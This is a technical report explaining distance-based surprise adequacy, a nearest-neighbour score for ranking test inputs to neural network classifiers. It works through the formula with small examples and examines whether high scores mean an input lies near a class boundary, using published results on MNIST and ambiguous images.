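# Distance-based surprise adequacy: scoring test inputs by nearest-neighbour distance to class activations

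## What does it mean for a test input to surprise a neural network?

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) scores a single input to a neural network classifier. A high score means that the input produced values inside the network unlike those that the training data produced. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed DSA in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* to help software testers find inputs unlike the training data. "Surprise" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the network has expectations, since the score only compares distances between lists of numbers.

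### Classifiers and activation vectors

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. In handwritten digit recognition, the input is a small greyscale image and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. Developers build the classifier from a training set of images, each labelled with the correct digit. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers match most of the labels. Researchers often use MNIST, a public collection of digit images. Kim and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 50,000 MNIST images, and it correctly classified 99.31% of 10,000 others.

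The network computes its answer in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation value. The input layer takes in pixels, the output layer gives one number for each of the ten digits, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. A function called softmax turns the ten output numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The digit with the highest probability is the predicted class, and that probability is the softmax confidence.

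Suppose a tester picks one hidden layer and records the value of every neuron in it while the network processes one image. The resulting list is the image's activation vector. The testing papers call it an activation trace, and *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025), a paper on the quality of test data, treats that term as a synonym for the more common "latent space vector". Obtaining the vector takes almost no extra computation, since the network computes these values anyway.

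The distance between two activation vectors from the same layer is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding values. For example, in a layer of only three neurons, a new image might give the vector (2, 0, 1). A training image of the digit 3 gives (2, 1, 1), at a distance of 1, and a training image of an 8 gives (0, 2, 1), at a distance of about 2.8. If no other training image is closer than the 3, the 3 is the new image's nearest neighbour.

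The same calculation could be done on pixels, but a 7 shifted slightly to the right can share few inked pixels with the original. Surprise adequacy assumes that distances between activations better indicate which inputs the network treats alike. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) compare activation values to the internal state of an ordinary program while it runs a function, so activations very different from any in training indicate a very different computation.

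### The price of a label

Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect, but a person has to label each one before anyone can check whether the network classifies it correctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, point out that several annotators typically cross-check each label, and that fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists to do this.

Driving video is among the more expensive data to label, because annotators have to colour in every object in a frame. Kim and colleagues, who carried out a 2020 study with Hyundai, could not disclose the company's costs, so they used Google Cloud's public price of 0.87 US dollars for each object that one worker outlines. A frame typically held five to ten objects, so with three workers per frame and 24 frames per second, labelling one second of video would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars.

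*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of labelling a test input with the value of finding an error. If a label costs c and each error found is worth v, the next label pays for itself only when the chance of finding an error is greater than c/v. At 1 dollar per label and 20 dollars per error, that chance has to exceed 5%. The MNIST network above misclassified 69 of 10,000 images, so a tester who labelled at random would find an error about once in 145 labels and lose money at those prices. A score that ranks likely errors first can make labelling worthwhile.

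### Why counting neurons does not help with one input

Testers of ordinary software have long had adequacy criteria for judging their tests. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain that a criterion can be a stopping rule, which declares a set of tests sufficient or insufficient, or a measurement, which gives the set a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1. Statement coverage, the standard example, can be used as a stopping rule that requires the tests to execute every statement at least once, and as a measurement of the percentage of statements they execute.

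Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network because the network's behaviour comes almost entirely from learned weights rather than from branches that a programmer wrote. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in their survey *Machine Learning Testing* that a single random input can execute 100% of the code. Pei and colleagues therefore introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold. Many refinements followed, and researchers are still evaluating them, now on language models, in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

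All of these counts describe a set of inputs. If one image activates 140 neurons and another activates 120, we cannot conclude that the first is more worth labelling, because some images simply activate more neurons than others. A finer criterion, k-multisection neuron coverage, is even less useful for single inputs. It divides the range of values each neuron took during training into k intervals and counts how many intervals the test set reaches. A single input gives each neuron one value, so if every value is within its training range, the input reaches one interval per neuron and its coverage is 1/k. With k at 1,000, the setting Kim and colleagues used in their comparison, every such image scores exactly 0.001. An image that drives some neurons outside their training range scores slightly less, and the count does not record how far outside they went.

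Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) observe in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, the journal version of their work, that nobody understands the role of an individual neuron well enough to explain what covering one more neuron achieves. Zhang and colleagues report early experiments on natural inputs that found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and its number of misclassified inputs.

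### Novelty against the training data

In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the count with a measure of diversity relative to the training data, arguing that networks are likely to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. The tester first runs the whole training set through the network and stores the activation vectors, then records the vector for each new input and measures how far it departs from the stored ones. This gives each input one continuous score, so the tester can rank images before anyone labels them.

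For a classifier, the comparison works best within the predicted class. An image that the network labels 3 may have an activation vector close to those of many training 8s. That vector is unremarkable compared with the whole training set but very unusual for a 3.

The word "adequacy" reflects Kim and colleagues' view that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". The tester learns nothing from an input with too little surprise, because the network handles familiar inputs without trouble. Kim and colleagues explain in the journal version that too much surprise leads the tester to spend effort on inputs that are unlikely to occur in use, such as a picture of a traffic sign in a test of an animal classifier. The proposal has no rule for how much surprise is too much. When Kim and colleagues needed an upper limit to measure how much of the range of surprise a test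 set covers, they chose it by hand for each network. A tester who starts with the highest-scoring inputs may therefore begin with irrelevant ones.

Kim and colleagues offered two ways to calculate surprise. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy uses kernel density estimation, which in effect places a small smooth bump on every training vector and adds the bumps up. The score is the negative logarithm of that total, so it is high where training data are sparse. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), the subject of this report, uses nearest neighbours to divide the input's distance from its predicted class by a distance between that class and the others. It needs classes, so it does not apply to a network that outputs, say, a steering angle. In 2020 the same group added a version that needs less computation. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the centre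 of the training vectors and allows for their spread in each direction.

Other researchers quickly adopted the idea. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, counted 105 citations in a little over two years and identified 15 papers that used surprise adequacy in experiments. These papers used it as a baseline for new methods, a substitute for missing labels, or a component of something larger. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) still lists it as one of five main families of methods for deciding which inputs to test first.

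### Unusual, near a boundary, or wrong

Testers have used surprise scores to judge whether an input is unusual, whether it lies near a class boundary, and whether the network's prediction for it is wrong. These questions are easy to confuse because their answers often coincide.

"Unusual" can describe where an input comes from or the activation vector it produces. An out-of-distribution input, such as a handwritten letter B given to a digit classifier, comes from a different source than the training data, but it need not produce an unusual activation vector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' activation vectors overlapped heavily with those of the cats, because the network hadn't needed to learn features that separate the two animals.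 A Mahalanobis distance score picked out the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC, the usual measure in this literature, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here a dog) above a random negative one (here an airplane, cat or truck).

A class boundary is the set of points where a network's prediction switches from one class to another. Two networks trained on the same data will have somewhat different boundaries, so an input at the boundary need not look ambiguous to a person. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test images for which a standard classifier spread its softmax probabilities most evenly. They judged subjectively that only 18 might reasonably pass for more than one digit. Some of the rest were not valid digits, and others were readable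 digits to which the network failed to give a high probability.

Whether the prediction is wrong depends on the true label, and neither of the other two properties determines it. A 5 at an unusual slant can be far from the training data and still be classified as a 5. A carelessly closed 4 can be close to the boundary with the 9s, in a region full of similar training images, and be classified as either digit. In a 2026 paper on ranking test inputs, Li and colleagues show which errors each property misses, using an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. A measure of confusion between the classes gave low scores to errors far from the boundary, including some outside the training data. A measure of how atypical a point was for its predicted class gave those errors high scores but underrated the errors close to the boundary.

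Softmax confidence is the obvious alternative to surprise scores for detecting errors, because it needs no training data or stored vectors. But it can also mislead. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate the two animals.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, to make the network misclassify them. They complicate the evidence because every successful one is both a manipulated input and an error. A score that separates them from clean test images with an AUROC near 1 has detected the manipulation, but could still be poor at finding the network's ordinary mistakes among the clean images. In 2018, Kim and colleagues examined the detection of adversarial examples and of ordinary mistakes in separate experiments.

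Papers on DSA switch between the three questions with little warning. The original paper describes surprise as novelty relative to the training data, then assumes that inputs closer to a class boundary are more surprising. The journal version describes DSA as a degree of "out-of-distribution-ness". *Latent Space Class Dispersion* treats being away from the training distribution as the same thing as being near the decision boundary, and *MetaSel* (2025), which is about choosing tests for fine-tuned networks, also describes DSA as prioritizing inputs near boundaries. In *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025), a higher DSA means that the input is harder for the network to classify, which is a claim about errors.

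## How is the distance-based score calculated?

DSA requires the training inputs, the new input and access to the values inside the network. The tester doesn't need to know the correct class of the new input. Kim and colleagues define a calculation that comes down to seven steps:

1. Run every training example through the network, and store its activation vector and the class that the network predicts for it.
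2. Run the new input through the network, and record its activation vector and predicted class.
3. Among the training examples with the same predicted class, find the one whose activation vector is nearest to that of the new input. This example is the reference point.
4. Measure the distance from the new input to the reference point. This is the own-class distance, a.
5. Starting from the reference point, and not from the new input, find the nearest training example with any other predicted class.
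6. Measure the distance from the reference point to that example. This is the class gap, b.
7. Divide a by b.

In symbols, let v(x) be the activation vector of the new input x, let u be the reference point, and let double bars stand for Euclidean distance. Then:

- a = ‖v(x) − v(u)‖
- b = the smallest value of ‖v(u) − v(t)‖ over all training examples t whose predicted class differs from that of u
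- DSA(x) = a / b

Both distances are measured from the reference point, and the new input affects b only by determining which training example is used as the reference point. Some later papers use the same name for a different ratio. For example, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures the denominator from the new input.

The tester carries out step 1 once for each trained network and must repeat it after retraining. For the MNIST network, Kim and colleagues first used all 320 neurons, which means storing 50,000 lists of 320 numbers. Current tools follow the same procedure. *ADEPT* (2026), a program that brings together many adequacy measures, extracts the activation vectors in a separate stage before calculating any scores.

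### An example with six training points

Suppose the chosen layer has only two neurons, so each activation vector is a point on a plane. The training set has six examples. The network predicts class A for the three at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and class B for the three at (4, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1).

Four new inputs arrive, and the network predicts A for all of them.

| Input | Activation vector | Reference point | a | b | DSA |
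|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| q | (2.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 4 | 0.625 |
| r | (−2.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 4 | 0.625 |
| s | (−40, 0) | (0, 0) | 40 | 4 | 10 |

All four inputs have the same reference point, (0, 0), and the nearest B to that point is (4, 0), so b is 4 in every row. The inputs q and r are on opposite sides of the reference point but get the same score, because a measures only an input's distance from that point.

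The input q is 1.5 from the B at (4, 0) and 2.5 from the nearest A. The network can still predict A, because its later layers calculate the prediction from learned weights, not from the nearest training example. DSA uses whichever class the network predicts. If another network with the same six points had predicted B for q, the reference point would be (4, 0), a would be 1.5, and the score would be 0.375.

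### Predicted classes and true labels

The classes in these steps are always the network's predictions. If the network classifies a training image of a 4 as a 9, that image belongs with the 9s. *FuzzInsight* (2026), a study of automatic test generation for neural networks, also searches for the nearest neighbour within the predicted class.

Grouping by true label would give almost the same scores for a network that classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, but the choice matters when the network gets many of them wrong. Suppose the training set above has a seventh example at (2, 0), whose true label is B but for which the network predicts A. This example becomes the reference point for q, so a is 0.5, b is the distance of 2 from (2, 0) to (4, 0), and the score is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If the tester grouped by true label, the reference point would still be (0, 0), but its nearest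 B would be the new example at (2, 0), and the score would be 2.5 / 2 = 1.25.

The lower score fits the stated aim of measuring novelty relative to the training data, because the network has already processed a similar example and predicted A for it too. But that prediction was wrong, and the prediction for q may be wrong for the same reason. DSA can therefore miss the kinds of errors that the network already made on its training set.

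Grouping by prediction helps when a label is wrong. If an annotator marks a clear 3 as an 8 but the network still predicts 3, grouping by prediction puts the image with the other 3s. If the tester grouped by label instead, the image would be an 8 surrounded by 3s. Those 3s would then have very small class gaps, so ordinary new 3s in the same region could get high scores.

DSA can also be calculated without training labels. The *Surprise Adequacy* page in the documentation for dnn-tip, a later software library, lists DSA's inputs as the activations and predictions for the training and test sets.

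### Properties of the score

DSA is zero when the new input's activation vector is identical to that of a training example with the same predicted class. Every training example therefore scores zero if the tester runs it through the finished network again. To find the typical scores for training data, the tester would have to exclude each example from the search for its own reference point.

One nearby training example is enough to make a score low. Weiss and colleagues point out that an input close to noise in the training set will wrongly appear unsurprising. In the six-point example, s is far from everything and scores 10. Adding a stray training example at (−40, 1), also predicted A, would give s a new reference point with a = 1 and b = 44. The score of s would then fall to about 0.02, lower than p's.

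The score has no upper limit. If s moves to (−400, 0), a becomes 400 while b stays at 4, and the score rises to 100. A score of 1 means only that the own-class distance equals the class gap, so the score is not a probability or a percentage. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues chose upper limits of 2.0 for MNIST and between 2.5 and 3.2 for three other image collections, which gives some idea of the usual scale.

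Rotating or shifting the whole activation space leaves DSA unchanged, because neither operation changes any distance. Uniform scaling also has no effect. If every coordinate in the example doubles, q has an own-class distance of 5 and a class gap of 8, and its score is still 0.625.

This matters because the size of activation values is partly arbitrary. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In such a network, a developer can multiply all the weights and biases leading into a hidden layer by ten and divide the weights leading out of it by ten without changing the network's predictions. Every activation value in that layer becomes ten times as large, and so does the own-class distance, but DSA stays the same.

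Scaling only some of the coordinates changes the score. Suppose a new input at (0, 3) is predicted A and its reference point is (0, 1), with a = 2 and b = 4, so the score a/b is 0.5. If the second neuron's values are all multiplied by ten, a rises to 20 while b stays at 4, and the score rises to 5. Neurons whose values vary widely can therefore dominate the result. DSA with plain Euclidean distance does not correct for this, but the Mahalanobis version does.

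The class gap is a property of the reference point, so the tester can calculate it once for each training example and store it. To score a new input, the tester then only has to search the predicted class for the reference point and look up its class gap, b. In the six-point example, all three training examples of class A have a class gap of 4 because each is directly opposite a B.

Because b depends on the reference point, a very small change in an input's activation vector can change b, and therefore the score, abruptly. Suppose the example also has a training point of class B at (0, 3). The class gap of (0, 0) is now 3 and that of (0, 1) is 2. A new input at (−2, 0.5), predicted A, is equally far from both, at about 2.06. If it moves down very slightly, its reference point is (0, 0) and it scores about 0.69. If it moves up very slightly, its reference point is (0, 1) and it scores about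 1.03.

### What dividing by the class gap achieves

Dividing the own-class distance by b can change the ranking only between inputs with different reference points, because inputs that share a reference point have the same b. In the six-point example, division turns 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 40 into 0.125, 0.625, 0.625 and 10, and the order stays the same.

An example with handwritten digits and invented distances shows why a tester might want this. Suppose the reference point of one new image is a training image of a 0, and the nearest image of any other digit is 10 units from that 0. The reference point of another new image is a 4, and the nearest image of any other digit is a 9, 2.5 units from that 4. If both new images are 2 units from their reference points, they are equally unusual by own-class distance. DSA gives the first a score of 0.2 and the second a score of 0.8, because 2 units is a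 small fraction of the distance from the 0 to the nearest other digit but most of the distance from the 4 to the 9.

Kim and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the two distances can be compared in several ways, and that they had chosen a simple one and left more complicated formulas to future work. They didn't derive the ratio from a theory of errors. The 2023 journal version uses the same formula, and in introducing the Mahalanobis version they concede that the best way to express surprise through distances between classes is hard to find. The difference a − b would have been just as simple, but it would change whenever the activation values were rescaled.

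Because DSA is a ratio, a small denominator can produce a high score by itself. If a training 4 is 0.1 units from a training 9, a new image that is 0.2 units from that 4 scores 2. The image may then rank near the top even though it is very similar to a training example of its predicted class. A high DSA can result from a large own-class distance (a), a small class gap (b), or both, so the tester has to look at a and b separately to tell which.

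### Why the score is limited to classifiers

Steps 3 and 5 both require classes. A network that steers a car outputs an angle from a continuous range, so there is no predicted class to search in and no other class to measure a gap to. Kim and colleagues tested two such networks, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, which predict steering angles from camera images. They calculated likelihood-based surprise for both, and later Mahalanobis surprise, but not DSA. They write that DSA "may not be easily applicable" to tasks of this kind, while Weiss and colleagues state that it applies only to classification.

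As a further reason, Kim and colleagues argue that without class boundaries, a new input can be far from another training input and still be in a crowded part of the activation space, where it isn't surprising. This is true of the distance to an arbitrary training input, but it is less convincing for the distance to the nearest one, because an input whose nearest neighbour is far away can't be in a crowded area. A tester could still calculate the nearest-neighbour distance for a steering network, but would have no class gap against which to judge whether that distance is large.

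Treating bands of steering angles as classes would not solve the problem. Two camera images with angles just on either side of a boundary would probably have very similar activation vectors, so the class gaps there would be close to zero. The scores would then depend heavily on where the tester drew the boundaries.

### The formula in released code

Kim, Feldt and Yoo released a program that calculates surprise adequacy. Its example script scores the MNIST test images and a set of adversarial examples, using only the last hidden layer. The program saves the activation vectors and the network's predictions, and the seven steps require no other information.

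Weiss and colleagues later rewrote this program to make it faster and tested their version against the original to confirm that the two are functionally equivalent. The formula in their paper agrees with the 2018 definition. It selects training examples by predicted class and measures the denominator from the reference point.

The code for DeepImportance, a testing method from 2020, includes another implementation, apparently adapted from the one by Kim and colleagues. It first groups the training examples by predicted class, then runs the same search function twice for each new input. The first search compares the new input's activation vector with the training vectors of its predicted class, and returns a and the reference point. The second compares the reference point's vector with the training vectors of all other predicted classes, and returns b. The program then divides a by b, as in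 the definition. It repeats the second search for every new input, even when several inputs share a reference point.

This implementation also shortens the activation vectors of convolutional layers, a step the formula does not specify. A convolutional layer applies each learned filter at many positions in the image, producing a grid of values for each filter. The program replaces each grid with its average, so the vector records how strongly the image matches a filter overall but not where the match occurs.

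Averaging could in principle cause a division by zero, because two different grids can have the same average. Training examples from different predicted classes could then have identical shortened vectors and a class gap of zero. Apart from rounding, this can't happen when a vector contains every value in a layer and no connection bypasses that layer, because two examples with identical vectors must then get the same prediction. The DeepImportance code has no safeguard against a zero gap. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* adds a small positive constant to the denominator of its own version to prevent division by zero.

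## Does a high score mean that an input is near a class boundary?

An input has a high DSA when it is far from the training examples of its predicted class, compared with the distance between that class and the others. This can happen near a class boundary, but it can also happen far from every boundary. A high score alone therefore doesn't establish that an input is near a boundary, although Kim and colleagues gave nearness to a boundary as a reason for using DSA.

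### The reasoning behind the claim

In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed that inputs closer to class boundaries are more surprising and add more to the diversity of a test set. They wrote that comparing the own-class distance with the class gap gives "a sense of how close to the class boundary" an input is. Their diagram shows two new inputs that the network assigns to the same class. They judge the one farther from its reference point, relative to the class gap, to be more surprising. That input is also closer to the boundary if both inputs lie on the side that faces the other class.

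Testers have good reason to look for inputs near class boundaries because, as *Latent Space Class Dispersion* points out, a little noise can push such an input into another class. It is less clear that a high a/b indicates such an input. The 2018 experiments examined accuracy, adversarial examples, choice of layer, coverage and retraining, but none measured how far an input was from a boundary. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues still considered it an open question whether surprise can approximate the boundaries of a model's behaviour.

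Other papers adopted the idea without testing it. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) describes inputs as more surprising under DSA when they are closer to inputs of other classes and farther from inputs of their own. The original formula includes an input's distance from its own class but not from any other class. The *ADEPT* toolkit, by contrast, offers DSA alongside a separate measure, deep boundary coverage, for how well a set of tests covers the network's decision boundaries.

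### Equal scores on opposite sides of a class

We can check the claim directly with the six-point example. Its three training points of class A have a first coordinate of 0, and its three points of class B have a first coordinate of 4. Suppose the network's prediction switches from A to B where the first coordinate is 3. The table lists the four earlier inputs and a new one, w, by their distance from this boundary. The true class of w is A, but the network predicts B.

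| Input | Activation vector | Predicted class | Distance to boundary | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | (2.5, 0) | A | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| w | (4.5, 0) | B | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| p | (0.5, 0) | A | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| r | (−2.5, 0) | A | 5.5 | 0.625 |
| s | (−40, 0) | A | 43 | 10 |

DSA does not measure nearness to the boundary. If it did, the scores would fall from the top row to the bottom, but s is the farthest from the boundary and has by far the highest score. The inputs q and r have equal scores, although r is eleven times as far from the boundary as q.

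Inputs with the same reference point and equal scores are all the same distance from that point. They lie on a circle around it in a layer of two neurons, on a sphere in a layer of three, and on the higher-dimensional equivalent in larger layers. The sphere counts only where the reference point is still the nearest training example of its class, but that part can include inputs on opposite sides, such as q and r.

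For a flat boundary, a single angle supplies the missing information. Let h be the distance from the reference point to the boundary, and let θ be the angle between the direction of the input and the shortest path to the boundary. Then:

- distance from the input to the boundary = h − a cos θ

In the example, h is 3. The input q lies directly towards the boundary, so cos θ is 1 and its distance to the boundary is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The input r lies directly away from the boundary, so cos θ is −1 and its distance is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. DSA depends on a but not on θ.

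In a large layer, most directions are nearly parallel to a given boundary. If an input departs from its reference point in a random direction among 320 neurons, the typical size of cos θ is about 0.06. An own-class distance of 2.5 would then change the distance to the boundary by about 0.14, but the score would be the same as for q. Real inputs don't depart in random directions, but the formula doesn't distinguish those that move towards a boundary from those that don't.

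A low score means that the input isn't close to the training examples of another class, relative to the class gap, but a high score doesn't show whether it is close. Let o be the other-class distance, measured from the input itself to the nearest training example of any other class. By the triangle inequality, o is between b − a and b + a. With a class gap of 4, a score of 0.125 means that o is between 3.5 and 4.5, while a score of 0.625 means only that o is between 1.5 and 6.5. The inputs q and r are at the two ends of that wider range.

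Measuring the denominator from the input restores some of the lost information. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* defines DSA this way. If we ignore the small constant it adds, this version gives q a score of about 1.67 and r a score of 0.38. The trust score also uses the distance from the input to the other class, and it separates the two inputs too.

### When a high score does indicate a boundary

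The claim holds for an input that moves straight from one compact class towards another. On the line from (0, 0) to (4, 0), the score is 0.25 at a first coordinate of 1, 0.5 at 2, and just under 0.75 as the input reaches the boundary at 3. Past the boundary, the network predicts B, the reference point becomes (4, 0), and the score drops to about 0.25 and continues to fall. On each side, the inputs closest to the boundary have the highest scores.

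This works because the members of each class are close together compared with the gap between the classes. If class A had training examples all along the line, an input near the boundary would be close to one of them and could get a low score. Real classes often differ from those in the example. Li and colleagues note that a single class may form several separate clusters in activation space, and that rare classes may have few training examples.

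A straight path between two classes also can't explain scores above 1, unless the input has gone past the nearest training example of the other class. Yet ordinary test images get such scores. Kim and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 2 into 1,000 equal intervals and counted how many contained a test image's score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the ordinary test set covered 66.2% of the intervals. Even if these were the lowest intervals, at least one image must have scored above 1.3, which means it was farther from its reference point than the nearest example of another class was.

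### Errors deep inside the wrong class

The network misclassifies the input w, but w gets the same low score as p. The network predicts B, so the search for a reference point covers only class B and finds (4, 0), at a distance of 0.5. Dividing this distance by the class gap of 4 gives a score of 0.125. The nearest training example of w's true class is 4.5 away, but the calculation doesn't use that distance.

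A 4 that the network mistakes for a 9 could get a low DSA score. If the earlier layers respond to its closed top as they do to the top of a 9, its activation vector will be close to those of the training 9s. DSA compares only activation vectors, not the images themselves. A low score therefore shows that the network processed the image much as it processed its training 9s, which can happen whether the prediction is right or wrong.

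*Latent Space Class Dispersion* makes a related criticism with a diagram of two inputs that truly belong to the same class. The network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly, but the ratio a/b is about the same for both. The paper concludes that DSA fails to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions. Like p and w, the diagram proves only that equal scores are possible, and experiments are needed to measure how often they occur in practice.

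The paper's experiment gives weaker evidence than it first appears to. It used images that were altered automatically, with changes such as blur and fog, and that the network misclassified during this process. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy was 92.83% on the ordinary test set and below 10% on the altered images. Yet the reported surprise value was lower for the altered images (0.49 to 0.53) than for the test set (0.62). For handwritten digits and traffic signs, the altered images had higher values than the test set.

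These values measure surprise coverage, which is the share of 1,000 score intervals that a set of images reaches. The SVHN test set had 26,032 images and each altered set had about 14,300, so the test set had more chances to reach different intervals. The result therefore doesn't establish that the misclassified images had lower scores individually. The paper suggests that outliers in the training data skewed the calculation, which is possible because a single outlier can serve as a reference point.

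As an alternative, the paper proposes measuring the distance from each test input to the centre of its true class. In the example, the centre of class A is (0, 0), so p is 0.5 away and w is 4.5 away. This separates the correct prediction from the error, but only because the tester already knows that w belongs to A. The distance from w to the centre of its predicted class is also 0.5. Testers can use the alternative to assess a labelled test set, but not to decide which inputs to label. If they have the true labels, they can find the errors by comparing the labels with the predictions.

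### Classes that shrink to points

Some networks have almost perfectly compact classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues for a long time, each class's activation vectors in the last hidden layer cluster more and more tightly around their average, the class centre. The centres also become equally spaced. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that the network then assigns a new input to the class with the nearest centre.

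The usual setting is a training set with classes of equal size and a network that already classifies all of it correctly. According to *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023), the collapse occurs as training continues past that point and further reduces the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimizes. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes the resulting arrangement as provably optimal for standard training objectives.

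The consequence for DSA is a derivation from these properties, not an experimental finding. Let C be the number of classes, and let R be the distance from each class centre to the average of all the centres. Seen from that average, the centres all lie at equal angles to one another and their positions add up to zero, so the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). Every pair of centres is therefore the same distance D apart:

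- D = R √(2C / (C − 1))

With ten classes, D is about 1.49R.

In a complete collapse, every training vector is at its class centre. The reference point of a new input is then the centre m of its predicted class, and the nearest training example of any other class is always D away. The class gap b is the same for every input, and the score reduces to:

- DSA(x) = ‖v(x) − m‖ / D

DSA therefore gives inputs the same ranking as their distance from the centre of the predicted class. In practice the collapse is never complete, but if every training vector is within a distance e of its class centre, b lies between D − 2e and D + 2e. If e is 5% of D, b is within 10% of D, so dividing by b still has little effect.

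The boundary between two classes is now halfway between their centres, D/2 from each. An input with a score below 0.5 is at least (0.5 − DSA) × D from every boundary. A score above 0.5 does not guarantee any such distance, but the input need not be close to a boundary. Suppose an input is 3D from its class centre, in a direction at right angles to the directions of all the other centres. Its score is 3, but it is still D/2 from the nearest boundary, the same distance as the class centre.

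The score also fails to reveal errors like w. If the last-layer vector of a misclassified image coincides with the centre of the wrong class, the image scores zero. The output layer also gives it the same probabilities as the training examples there, so the network will be confidently wrong. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* addresses such errors by comparing a network's predictions at many stages of its training, on the grounds that correct predictions tend to be more stable.

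The derivation covers only the last hidden layer and assumes that the class centres are evenly spaced. Kim and colleagues also calculated DSA from earlier layers and from all neurons together, where the gaps between classes may differ widely. Test inputs also need not cluster as tightly as the training data, so their distances to their own class can still vary.

### Images that belong to two classes

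An image that could be either a 3 or an 8 should be close to the boundary between those classes in any well-trained network, so ambiguous images can be used to test the claim on real networks. Weiss and colleagues ran such a test in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, although their aim was to compare error detectors in general. They call an image truly ambiguous if it has a nonzero probability of belonging to more than one class, whatever a particular network predicts.

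Existing test sets contain few such images, so the researchers generated their own with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. They trained each autoencoder on only two classes, in a way that separated the compressed images into two clusters. Rebuilding an image from a point between the clusters gives a mixture of both classes. Another part of the system estimated the probability of each class, and the new test sets include only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

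This produced 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for MNIST, and as many for Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing and accessories. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images predicted the more probable class for 53% of the ambiguous MNIST test images and 51% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. The more probable class was among their top two predictions for 98% and 94%, respectively. These results are roughly what one would expect if each image fits two classes about equally well. The researchers looked through 300 images from each set and found few bad examples among the digits. However, they noted that most pairs of clothing types have no realistic mixture, so many of the Fashion-MNIST images look like one item laid over another.

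They then compared 16 detectors on networks of four designs, training each design five times. Each detector had to separate ordinary test images from one of four other kinds:

- ambiguous images
- adversarial examples from four types of attack
- corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones
- invalid images, which came from the other collection, so that a digit classifier received clothing and a clothing classifier received digits

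They calculated DSA with only 30% of the training data to save computing time. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the detectors, with MNIST before the slash and Fashion-MNIST after it.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | 0.97 / 0.90 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
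| Dissector | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |
| DSA | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. The ensemble figures use the average softmax probabilities of the 20 networks. Dissector checks whether the activations at each layer support the final prediction, and the autoencoder detector measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the image.

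DSA did well on the three kinds of unusual image but failed on the ambiguous ones. Its AUROC was 0.48 on MNIST, which is close to guessing, and 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST, which is worse. A tester who started with the highest-scoring Fashion-MNIST images would have reached most of the ambiguous ones late. Simple softmax measures showed almost the opposite pattern. Even the difference between the two highest probabilities, which is small near a boundary, had an AUROC of 0.96 on MNIST and 0.91 on Fashion-MNIST.

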